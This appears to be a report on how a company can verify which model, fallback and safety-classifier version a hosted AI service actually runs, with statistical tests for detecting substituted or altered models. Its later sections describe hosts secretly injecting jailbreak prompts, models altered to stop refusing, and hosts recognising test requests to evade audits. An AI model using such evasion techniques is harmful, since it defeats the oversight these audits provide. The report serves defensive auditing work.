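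Anthropic's default routing picks a fallback model according to the category of the refusal, but Anthropic's list of models does not give the routing for each one. A deployer that wants to know in advance which model will answer can name up to three fallback models from a permitted list. If a fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal, so a sudden rise in refusals could mean a shortage of capacity on the weaker model, with no change in the safeguards.

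When OpenAI limits access after suspicious cyber activity, its API returns an error with the code "cyber_policy". Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers have also had a dashboard that groups blocked requests by the identifiers they assign to end users. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* directs users to the API request logs to see which model responded when a flagged request is rerouted in Codex.

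The host supplies all of these labels. They reveal changes that the host's software records correctly, but a faulty or dishonest host could return the expected name with another model's answer. Detecting that requires statistical tests on the answers.

### What a fixed name keeps fixed

A date in a model's name used to be a fairly good sign of a fixed snapshot, but this changed with the Claude 4.6 generation, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. The undated name "claude-opus-5" is a fixed snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-5", also undated, is an alias for the latest dated version of an older model. A deployer has to look up each name to learn whether it is a snapshot or an alias.

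Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same ID. The promise therefore covers the refusal training in the weights but not the classifiers. If a customer notices unexpected behaviour on a stable ID, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update "the most likely cause".

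OpenAI makes a broader, less specific promise that a snapshot lets customers lock in a version so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page in the developer manual, lists only one snapshot or alias, the undated name "gpt-6-astra". OpenAI also says that it is still calibrating its automated cyber safeguards, so a deployer shouldn't assume that the promise of consistent behaviour covers them.

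Between mid-January and 7 August 2026, OpenAI used its changelog to announce models, prices, features, new access tiers and some changes to its servers, but listed no change to a cyber classifier or its threshold. OpenAI was calibrating its classifiers during part of this period, so it most likely does not list such changes there.

Hosts set their own launch and retirement dates for models. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 8 September 2026 as the model's launch date on Bedrock, five days after OpenAI published its system card, and 8 September 2027 as the earliest possible retirement date. A retirement date matters to Larkfield because an attestation about that version cannot apply after it. Customers may get about six months' warning of a removal. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 2 June 2026 that it would remove three image models on 1 December, and it named a replacement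 for each.

| | Anthropic's API | OpenAI's API | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | Every model ID, dated or undated | Names listed as snapshots, such as gpt-6-astra | Bedrock's own model IDs, such as anthropic.claude-fable-5-1 |
| Names whose target or route can vary | Short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | Aliases such as chat-latest | Prefixes such as "us." and "global.", which set where a request may run |
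| Retirement | A schedule for each ID; Fable 5 stays until at least 9 June 2027 | Dated notices with a recommended replacement | Bedrock's own dates; Fable 5.1 stays until at least 1 September 2027 |
| Signals of a block or switch | Answering model, stop reason, category and list of attempts | An error code for cyber blocks; the answering model in the logs after a Codex reroute | Stop reason and restriction category for Fable 5.1 |
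| Classifiers | Anthropic says they can change under a fixed ID | No classifier change in the changelog from mid-January to 7 August 2026 | AWS says that Fable 5.1 has them but gives no release number |

None of the three gives customers a classifier version alongside the model version. Larkfield's rewritten attestation therefore specifies "release 7" of the classifiers. Without a release number, Larkfield couldn't tell from the documents whether the classifiers running in October are the ones that passed a test in July.

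Which hosts support a safeguard can also change within months, so a statement about this needs a date. In June, Anthropic offered its server-side fallback only on its own API. The fallback now also works on the Anthropic-managed version of its Google Cloud service.

### One model with different safeguards

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as their predecessors were. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to participants in Project Glasswing, a restricted program. A deployer can at least tell these configurations apart by name.

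A hurried reader can still confuse Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2. In the comparison table on Anthropic's product page for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the cybersecurity scores in the Fable 5.2 column belong to Mythos 5.2, as small labels beside them indicate. These scores include the 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cyber test. A customer who buys Fable 5.2, however, gets a service whose safeguards reroute many cyber requests to weaker models.

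OpenAI often sells different safeguards under one model name. Daybreak Blue is its access level for verified defenders. Daybreak Red, the level above it, covers advanced work such as authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and needs separate approval. The table shows how OpenAI applies its safeguards to general-purpose models and to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model.

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
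|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

The public and restricted forms of Astra share a name, and a customer's approval and settings determine which form the customer gets. A security team with Blue access that moved from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol would go back to standard refusals, even though its access level had not changed.

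Astra's system card gives a 92% completion rate for exploit requests under Daybreak Blue, which doesn't match OpenAI's current rules for the model. OpenAI now applies standard safeguards to Astra under Blue and says it is working on extending reduced refusals to that level. A Blue customer should therefore expect a completion rate closer to the card's default figure. A reader who relied only on the label "Daybreak Blue" would have used the wrong row of test results.

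One model can also have two names. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the default snapshot for the alias "gpt-daybreak-blue-latest", with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that Blue customers get the model without the system-level cyber screening in standard deployments. But OpenAI warns approved customers that system-level messages may still block or reroute some of their requests.

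### How a deployer can establish its own access level

A deployer's contract or approval letter shows what access it may have, but the access it uses depends on its settings. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Daybreak approval changes nothing until an owner of the organisation's API account turns the program on for a particular project, and a key from another project does not provide the access.

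Suppose Larkfield used OpenAI's API and its security staff had Daybreak approval for their own penetration tests. Larkfield would want to confirm that its product did not share their access. OpenAI forbids the use of Daybreak for customer-facing traffic, but Larkfield could still break that rule by accident if its product used a key from the wrong project. It could check as follows:

1. An organisation owner opens the settings of the product's project, finds "Daybreak model access" and saves a dated copy showing that both levels are off.
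2. The programmers confirm that the product's key belongs to that project. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak on an organisation's default project, so a key from there is the safer choice.
3. They set the access field in every request to "standard". If an approved project leaves the field out, models older than GPT-6.1 Terra default to the highest Daybreak level available. From GPT-6.1 Terra onward, an empty field means standard refusals.
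4. They ask OpenAI to confirm the result in writing. OpenAI says that some older organisation-wide access may continue while it moves customers to project settings, so the project page alone may not settle the matter.

A trial request cannot conclusively show an account's access level. To help approved customers confirm their access, OpenAI suggests asking for a working exploit of CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in the web software React Server Components. It warns that a refusal can result from stale credentials, a wrong model name or a policy limit, as well as from missing access. Larkfield would hope for a refusal, but that wouldn't be conclusive either, because a model can refuse one exploit while the account still has looser settings for others. A normal answer to an ordinary question doesn't help show which access level the account has.

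On Bedrock, the name in the deployer's code is more informative. OpenAI gives Daybreak Blue the identifier "openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol", which Larkfield could search for in its code and logs. For Fable 5.1, AWS requires customers to choose a data-retention mode called "aws_review", which Larkfield could find in its settings. This setting would confirm that Larkfield had accepted AWS's review arrangement, but would show little about how closely AWS examines its traffic.

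Access can also change without any action by the deployer. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts, whose owners had to apply again. This made the safeguards on those accounts stricter. It also implies that OpenAI's records had listed some people as properly verified when they were not. A signed list of access levels would include any such errors made when the levels were assigned.

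### Resellers and partners

When a reseller holds the account with the provider, the access level and the logs belong to the reseller. The provider can truthfully say that the reseller's account has standard safeguards without knowing that Larkfield exists. Larkfield therefore needs the reseller to say which account serves Larkfield's requests, which model the reseller asks for, and whether the reseller turns on fallback or changes any labels before passing a response along.

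An intermediary can pass on most of the evidence. An example response on Cloudflare's manual page for Claude Fable 5 includes the model name and stop reason, along with Cloudflare's own note on the source of the account key. Larkfield could ask a reseller for the same fields, plus the list of attempts and the provider's request number. The provider could use that number to look up a disputed response in its records.

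OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from reselling their restricted access or building it into products for others, and runs a separate program for security firms that serve clients. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* reports that OpenAI named 16 such firms in August 2026, including IBM, KPMG and CrowdStrike. These partners use the model and give their clients the findings. Safeguards such as logging, human oversight and limits on what the partner may test vary by engagement, so a client has to check its contract with the partner, rather than OpenAI's general description, to find out which ones apply.

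### Changes behind an unchanged name

In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure faults that had degraded Claude's answers during August and early September. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The share rose after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, reaching 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Two more faults began on 25 August and disrupted how the model chose tokens. One of them put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions.

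Users' complaints prompted the investigation. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults also overlapped and affected different hardware at different rates, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. None of the faults concerned cyber safeguards, but they arose in routing and token selection, which a fixed model ID does not cover. If a provider with full access can take a month to find and fix such a fault, a deployer that sees only its own traffic could easily take longer.

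Providers themselves announced several changes in 2026. On 3 February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software, and said the weights were the same. On 13 March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told customers that some results might improve. Neither model got a new name. Customers could learn of these changes on the day they were announced, but OpenAI did not say how long the image bug had existed.

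A change to Claude Fable 5 is closer to Larkfield's concern. Anthropic updated the model's biology safeguards to substantially reduce false positives, without changing the model's name. Legitimate researchers would welcome the change, but a deployer that had promised its customers a certain level of protection would also need to know whether more harmful requests now got through. It couldn't infer that from a lower false positive rate.

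Fallback can also change which model responds under a given name, as outside testers of Fable 5 discovered. A chart published with *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, so a score recorded there under the name Fable 5 would come at least partly from another model. Anthropic had documented the fallback, but testers who relied on the name would still have wrongly credited the whole score to Fable 5.

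The oldest and simplest case is the moving alias, a name that stays the same while the provider changes the model behind it. OpenAI introduced the alias "chat-latest" on 5 May 2026 and announced new versions behind it on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. It recommends other models for products in regular use. In a 2023 study of drift in ChatGPT, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The March version answered 21% of the sensitive questions directly and the June version 5%, which shows that a change of version can strengthen a safeguard as well as weaken it.

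### What an AI bill of materials records

A manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts of a product. Security teams use a software version to find out which of their programs contain a vulnerable component. An article by lawyers on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' publications, describes an AI version based on guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners issued in 2026. It records:

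- the models in a system and their versions
- the datasets for training and fine-tuning, and where they came from
- the software and infrastructure that the system depends on
- outside services, including those the system reaches through an API
- other elements that matter for security.

A companion record, the model's provenance, shows who modified the model, what tests they ran and how the model changed over time. If the provider distributes the model as files, a digital signature can tie this record to a particular file.

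For Larkfield's assistant, a useful bill of materials would list the Corvus 2 snapshot of 15 June, Corvus 1 as the fallback, release 7 of the classifiers, the cloud platform and the version of the software library that sends the requests. A bill that listed only "Corvus 2" would omit most of the safeguards. Larkfield should therefore ask its provider to list each classifier as a component with its own release number.

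Such a list helps most after something has gone wrong. If the provider discovered that release 6 of its classifier had missed a kind of attack, Larkfield could see at once whether and when it had depended on that release. The list would not show how often the classifier worked. Mondaq's lawyers warn that standards for these records are still immature, and that a vendor's word may not be enough for a court case, a regulator or a forensic investigation. They recommend contracts that require the vendor to update the record when it retrains a model or switches a component. Without updates, the list could describe a service that no longer exists.

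### A version-change check for Larkfield

Larkfield can build its check around a log with one entry per request. It doesn't have to store customers' code. Each entry needs:

- the time, the request number, and a code that links turns of the same conversation
- the host, the routing option and the type of API
- the model name Larkfield sent, the name on the response and the full list of attempts
- the stop reason and any refusal category or error code
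- the project that the key belongs to and the access setting in the request.

Larkfield also saves dated copies of the provider's system card, change list, retirement notices and list of permitted fallback models, along with its own account settings. Each week, a program compares the new copies with the previous week's. A person needs to check the settings too, because a program running with the wrong key would save the wrong project's settings.

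Comparing model names takes some care. Suppose Larkfield sends 40,000 requests in a week and gets 39,780 responses labeled Corvus 2 and 220 labeled Corvus 1. For 200 of the 220, the log shows a cyber flag followed by a fallback, which the attestation allows. The other 20 have no flag. If the host keeps a conversation on the fallback model for a time after a flag, as Anthropic does, some of the 20 may be later turns of a flagged conversation. Larkfield links the turns of each conversation and finds that this explains 17. The remaining three contradict the clause that every request goes to Corvus 2 unless a cyber flag intervenes, so Larkfield sends their request numbers to the provider.

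The weekly number of cyber flags is also worth watching. If about 200 requests a week normally trigger the classifier and the number falls to zero while traffic stays the same, the drop is very unlikely to be chance. The classifier may have stopped running on Larkfield's requests, or the host may have stopped labelling its refusals. A fall from 200 to 150 is harder to interpret, since one large customer could cause it by changing the kind of code it submits.

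Not every change should end the attestation. Larkfield's version permits new classifier releases that meet the 92% floor, so it needs a rule for each kind of event.

| Event | Where Larkfield would notice it | Effect on the attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the Corvus 2 snapshot, or Larkfield moves to another | Retirement notice or Larkfield's own release record | All of it lapses |
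| A response names a model that the attestation does not allow | Request log | The clause on the model lapses until the provider explains the response |
| The provider changes the fallback model | List of permitted models or request log | The clause on the model lapses |
| A new classifier release has a test result of at least 92% | Provider's change list | It continues, and Larkfield files the result |
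| A new classifier release has no test result, or one below 92% | Provider's change list | The clause on how well the safeguards work lapses |
| The account gets an exemption or a different access level | Account settings or a notice from the provider | The clause on the account lapses |
| Larkfield changes its host, reseller or type of API | Larkfield's own release record | The clause on hosts lapses until the provider confirms the new route |
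| Cyber flags stop or change sharply without a known cause | Weekly counts | It continues for now, but Larkfield asks the provider to investigate |

Some rows depend on the provider's cooperation. Larkfield can detect a new host or an unexpected model name itself, but it will normally learn of a new classifier release only if the provider reports it. The contract can set a deadline for that notice. Larkfield should also give the attestation an expiry date, perhaps three months after signature, so that it does not rely on an old statement indefinitely if a change goes unreported.

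When a clause lapses, Larkfield can keep its assistant running. It can stop repeating that clause to customers, note the date and ask the provider for a replacement that covers the whole period since the change. If the replacement covered only the period from its signing, and a customer later asked about an incident between the change and the signing, Larkfield would have its own log but no statement from the provider about the safeguards then in force.

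## Statistical tests for a changed model

Because the host supplies the labels in Larkfield's log, Larkfield needs separate evidence of which model is answering. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. But Larkfield can send requests and compare the answers without anyone's help.

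One unexpected answer is weak evidence that the model has changed, because hosted models usually pick each token partly at random and can give different answers to the same request. Larkfield therefore has to compare many answers and judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

### The two-sample test

Statisticians use a two-sample test for this kind of comparison. It has four parts:

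- The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in the test, both services give each possible answer with the same probability.
- The reference sample is a set of answers that the tester collected earlier or got from a model it trusts.
- The test statistic is a number that tends to be larger the more the two samples differ.
- The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The tester raises an alarm if the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, often 5%.

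A permutation test finds the p-value by shuffling. Suppose Larkfield asks Corvus 2 to rate the severity of one flaw ten times in July and ten times in October. The model answers "high" eight times and "medium" twice in July, then "high" three times and "medium" seven times in October. The test statistic is the difference between the July and October shares of "high", which is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

If nothing has changed, the dates on the answers don't matter. Larkfield can mix all 20 answers, split them at random into two groups of ten and calculate the difference again. About 7% of all possible splits give a difference of at least 0.5, so the p-value is about 0.07. With so few answers, even a fall from 80% to 30% would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

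Longer answers need a different statistic, because two of them seldom match exactly even when they come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions by comparing answers in pairs. Let *a* and *a*′ be two answers from the reference, *b* and *b*′ two answers from the service under test, and *k* a score for how similar two answers are. For one prompt,

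MMD = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*a*, *b*)],

where E means the average over all such pairs. In words, the MMD adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. The tester then averages the result over the prompts.

The similarity score that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two July answers match at 20 positions on average, two October answers at 22, and a July answer and an October answer at 17. The MMD is 20 + 22 − 2 × 17 = 8. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. Larkfield would again use shuffling to check whether 8 is unusually large.

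An MMD of zero doesn't prove that the distributions are the same, because this score depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "safe code" half the time and "risky flaw" the other half, while another answers "safe flaw" half the time and "risky code" the other half. Each word appears in each position as often for one model as for the other, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

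### Detecting changes from text alone

Gao and colleagues tested their method on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They altered the models in ways that a host might, such as quantisation, which saves money by storing the weights with fewer bits. Each test compared an original model with an altered version, using 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a short Wikipedia passage and an average of ten answers per prompt from each model. The median power, or probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4% at the 5% significance level.

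Power varied widely between models. For Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the test almost always detected 4-bit weights but detected 8-bit weights only 8% of the time. That is barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate, so a deployer could learn almost nothing about 8-bit quantisation from a test that raised no alarm.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples. After one pass through the data, they detected the change more than half the time, even though their prompts came from Wikipedia. Training on one subject often shifts a model's answers on others. Larkfield might therefore notice a difference even on harmless prompts if the provider retrained Corvus 2 in a way that weakened its refusals.

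In the summer of 2024 the team audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a host offers a model) from nine companies, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as a different model's would. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and adds that the team shared no results with the companies before publication.

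### Tests that use token probabilities

A tester with a trusted copy of the model needs fewer requests to the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use 100 prompts from real chat logs. For each prompt, they request one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy. They score every answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens as predictions. If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores. Over 100 prompts, the positions should therefore spread evenly, and they use a standard statistical test to check this.

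Zhu and colleagues also studied a change that could directly weaken safeguards, in which the host secretly adds a jailbreak prompt to users' requests. They tried three such prompts on each of two models and varied the share of requests affected from none to all. Averaged over those shares, the test's power was between 86% and 90%. The test also detected fine-tuning on harmful answers within the first pass through the training data. It mostly missed 8-bit quantisation, with an average power of about 5% on two of three models.

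According to *DiFR* (2025), the test by Zhu and colleagues requires access to a model's token scores, whereas the MMD test needs only samples of text. The scores come from a trusted copy of the model, so the test works only for models with public weights.

Some services report token probabilities, which makes testing much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches. The test therefore averages each token's value over several requests, calculates the average absolute difference between two sets of requests, and finds the p-value by repeatedly shuffling requests between the sets.

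This was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning in some models. The researchers compared methods on 290 altered versions of five small models, using ten samples per prompt. Many of the alterations were deliberately tiny. They measured AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than an unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their method reached 0.915 and the MMD test 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly testing would cost $0.14 a year with their method and $146 with the MMD test.

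Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The 37 are therefore unconfirmed, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Many deployers can't use this method, because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned token probabilities. Access can also shrink, as it did in September 2025, when OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

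### Tests against a trusted endpoint

Larkfield doesn't have Corvus 2's weights, but it could open an account with the provider and compare the cloud platform with the provider's own API. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, designed a test for this situation. It relies on obscure numerical facts that a model answers consistently, even if it gets them wrong. The tester proceeds in three steps:

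1. It asks the trusted endpoint to propose obscure facts and keeps the questions that get the same answer each time.
2. It asks the questions again to measure how often the trusted endpoint disagrees with itself, and sets an upper limit *p*₀ on that rate.
3. It puts the questions to the suspect service and counts the disagreements. If the service gives *n* usable answers and *k* of them disagree, the p-value is the probability of at least *k* disagreements in *n* trials that each have probability *p*₀.

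For example, with 200 usable answers and a limit of 4%, Larkfield would expect at most about eight disagreements on average. By chance, 12 or more would occur in about one test in ten, but 20 or more would occur in fewer than one test in a thousand.

Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions with a model from the same price tier or a cheaper one, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With 16 comparisons, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. A later round of 28 comparisons also produced no false alarms. In a field study, the team flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers, and six of the flagged endpoints were selling access to Claude models. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

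A service can also vary over time. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sends many identical requests, sorts the answers into categories, and calculates how far the counts deviate on average from the probabilities that a trusted endpoint reports. It also has the service write 20 long sequences and measures how improbable each one is according to the trusted endpoint. An unusually large deviation in a few sequences can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the average.

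Across seven hosted routes, the average deviation had little detectable association with accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. However, severe deviations in the long sequences coincided with pass rates that fell as multi-step computer tasks depended on more of the model's output. Seven routes are too few to establish a cause, but the result is relevant to products like Larkfield's that may call a model many times.

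The timing of requests also affects what Larkfield can find. If a host used an altered model in one hour out of 20, a test confined to one random hour would have a 5% chance of falling in an altered hour. Spreading the test over ten random hours would raise the chance of including at least one altered hour to about 40%.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on coding agents, which are programs that read, edit and run code. Its method uses evidence from coding tasks and separate test questions to compare a service with several configurations that the provider is allowed to use. It rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration accounts for all the evidence.

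| Method | Requests to the service | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, by Gao and colleagues | About 250 short answers | Samples from public weights, a trusted endpoint or an earlier date |
| Rank-based uniformity test, by Zhu and colleagues | One answer to each of 100 prompts | A local copy of the weights |
| Log-probability tracking, by Chauvin and colleagues | Ten one-token answers per test, or one an hour for monitoring | Token probabilities from the service, and earlier ones or another endpoint's |
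| KBF, by Fang and colleagues | 105 to 681 questions for the first 16 models, up to ten per request | A trusted endpoint |
| Ventor-QTest, by Wu and colleagues | Repeated short requests and 20 long sequences | A trusted endpoint that reports token probabilities |
| CertClaim, by Lu and colleagues | One or more batches of coding tasks, plus separate questions | Samples from each permitted configuration, using public weights or the provider's own endpoint |

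### The reference sample for a closed model

With an open-weight model, a deployer can run the published weights and compare their outputs with those of a hosted service. Corvus 2's weights are private, so Larkfield has no independent copy to run. It can compare the service only with samples it collected earlier or with another endpoint it trusts.

Comparing new outputs with earlier samples can show that the model has changed, but not that the original model was the right one. If the cloud platform was already serving a cheaper model when Larkfield collected its July sample, an October test that found no change would only suggest that the platform was still serving that model. Larkfield should therefore collect its reference sample as close as possible to the date of the provider's own safeguard test, and compare it with a sample collected from the provider's API at the same time.

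A second endpoint also helps locate the source of a change. Suppose Larkfield samples both the cloud platform and the provider's API in July and again in October. If only the platform's answers have changed, the platform is the likely source. If both have changed in the same way, the provider has probably updated the model or its software. If neither has changed, the provider could still have been serving the wrong model through both endpoints since before July.

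The settings must match too. Gao and colleagues had to wrap each prompt in the same hidden formatting as the hosts, because the formatting can affect the answers. The standard format for Llama-3.1 inserts the current date, so otherwise identical requests sent on different days could contain different text. Larkfield should save its full requests and sampling settings with the July answers, and use the same account type and host region in October.

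### False alarms from repeated testing

Suppose Larkfield runs a test every day at the 5% level. Even if nothing ever changes, it should expect

365 × 0.05 = 18.25

false alarms a year. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one in a 30-day month is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Using the same July reference sample every day makes the results less independent. The expected total stays the same, but an unusual reference sample could make the false alarms come in clusters.

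The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, Larkfield would use a daily level of

0.05 / 365 ≈ 0.00014.

A permutation test would also need at least about 7,300 shuffles a day, because fewer could not reliably establish such a small p-value.

The correction reduces power. Suppose the test statistic follows a bell curve and one test at the 5% level would detect a certain change 80% of the time. At the corrected level, the same test would detect that change only about 12% of the time. Larkfield would need about 3.2 times as many answers on each side to restore 80% power.

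The table compares four rules for this invented case. The retest uses new answers on both sides. The weekly test combines seven days of requests and uses a reference sample seven times as large.

| Rule | Expected false alarms per year | Power of the first full test after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test at 5% | 18 | 80% |
| Daily test at 5%, with an alarm only if a retest agrees | 0.9 | 64% |
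| Daily test with the Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | 12% |
| Weekly test with the Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | Over 99% |

The corrected daily test has several chances to detect a lasting change. If its results were independent, it would raise an alarm within a week about 61% of the time. The weekly test is more likely to detect the change with the same number of requests, but Larkfield would have to wait up to a week longer. That delay may be acceptable for a gradual check on an attestation that lasts three months.

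Gao and colleagues made a similar correction when they tested an endpoint with three sets of prompts, dividing their 1% significance level by three. Wu and colleagues use the Holm procedure, a somewhat more powerful version of the Bonferroni correction, when they test several routes. In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only when a statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That threshold makes chance alarms unlikely, but the team may have missed many smaller changes in addition to the 37 it detected.

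### How safeguards can change while the model stays the same

Any of these tests can miss the removal of a cyber classifier. If Larkfield sends requests to continue encyclopaedia passages, the classifier should let them all through. The model's answers would follow the same distribution with the classifier on or off, so sending more harmless requests would not reveal the change. The same applies to account monitoring and identity checks. Larkfield has to send requests that should trigger these safeguards to detect a change in them, as it would in a test of refusal and blocking rates.

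Refusal training is part of the weights, so these tests have a better chance of detecting a change to it. The evidence from fine-tuning is encouraging, but the tests can miss a targeted alteration. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, altered to stop it refusing requests. After they adjusted the MMD test to accept the provider's permitted configurations, it was worse than chance at separating the altered model from the original, with an AUC of 0.37. A deployer would most want to detect this kind of change, because the altered model may handle ordinary requests almost normally.

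In its developers' own experiments, CertClaim detected the altered model, and its average AUC across all experiments was above 0.99. The evidence for closed models is narrower because the developers report one of the method's evidence channels only for open-weight models. Larkfield couldn't assume the method would work equally well on Corvus 2.

A result without an alarm therefore supports at most the first clause of Larkfield's attestation, about which model answers its requests. How strongly it supports that clause depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects a given change. If the power is 80% for a particular change, a single test would miss that change 20% of the time. Larkfield could estimate the power by applying its test to two models that it knows are different, such as Corvus 1 and Corvus 2, but the estimate would be a poor guide to the test's power to detect much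 smaller changes.

### How harmless changes raise alarms

An engineering change can also trigger an alarm even when every safeguard stays in place. When Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged it in every trial because its answers lacked the leading space that the reference answers had. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

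Fang and colleagues varied the role prompts, the randomness settings and the use of retrieved documents on five models. The MMD test raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials in which the underlying model was the right one. The answers may well have changed in those trials, because a new role prompt does change them, but such an alarm does not show that the host substituted another model.

A method can tolerate some changes to a service and still raise false alarms on others. KBF raised no false alarms in those 30 trials, but when Lu and colleagues tried it on honest services running Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode set as the model's documentation allows, it wrongly flagged them in 67.5% of audits. Each team had tested its method on a different set of changes, so a deployer should try a method on its own product's settings before relying on a published false alarm rate.

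Collecting more answers doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Using several open-weight models, Lu and colleagues compared honest services against a single default configuration. The average false accusation rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0% with four. The permitted configurations did behave differently, and a larger sample made the difference easier to detect.

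One possible solution is to tolerate small differences. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity as keeping the distance between the service's answers and those of the contracted model below a set limit. Lu and colleagues found that no single limit worked well in their experiments, because honest services in three permitted configurations were farther from the default than three altered versions of the model. With a limit wide enough to accept every permitted configuration, the test missed all three altered versions, including the one without refusals.

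CertClaim avoids a single wide limit by comparing the service with each permitted configuration separately. Larkfield could do the same by asking its provider to list the allowed reasoning modes, number formats and added system prompts in the attestation. Larkfield would need a reference sample for each combination. For a closed model, it could collect samples only for settings that the provider's API lets it choose, and would depend on the provider for the rest.

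After an alarm, Larkfield should first repeat the test with new answers, then check its own settings and the host's change notices. Wu and colleagues stress that text alone can't prove which component changed or whether the change was deliberate. Larkfield can send the results to the provider and ask for an explanation, but it shouldn't tell customers that the safeguards have weakened. It should rerun its safeguard tests promptly, because if the model has changed, its refusals may have changed too.

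### Hosts that recognise test requests

These methods assume that the host treats test requests like any others. A dishonest host could try to recognise them, answer them with the correct model, and send ordinary traffic to a cheaper or altered one. A fixed, public set of questions is especially vulnerable. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret only delays the problem, because the host sees them when the tester sends them. Adding new random details to each question prevents the host from preparing exact answers, but the host can still recognise the general type of request.

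Suppose a host sends 40% of ordinary traffic to another model and recognises three quarters of Larkfield's test requests. Only a quarter of the test requests get ordinary treatment, so Larkfield's sample contains

0.40 × (1 − 0.75) = 10%

answers from the wrong model. In simulations based on stored answers, Fang and colleagues needed a share of between 15% and 55%, depending on the pair of models, to detect mixed traffic 95% of the time. Larkfield would probably miss this substitution even though it affects two fifths of its customers' requests. If the host recognised every test request, the share would be zero and no number of requests would help.

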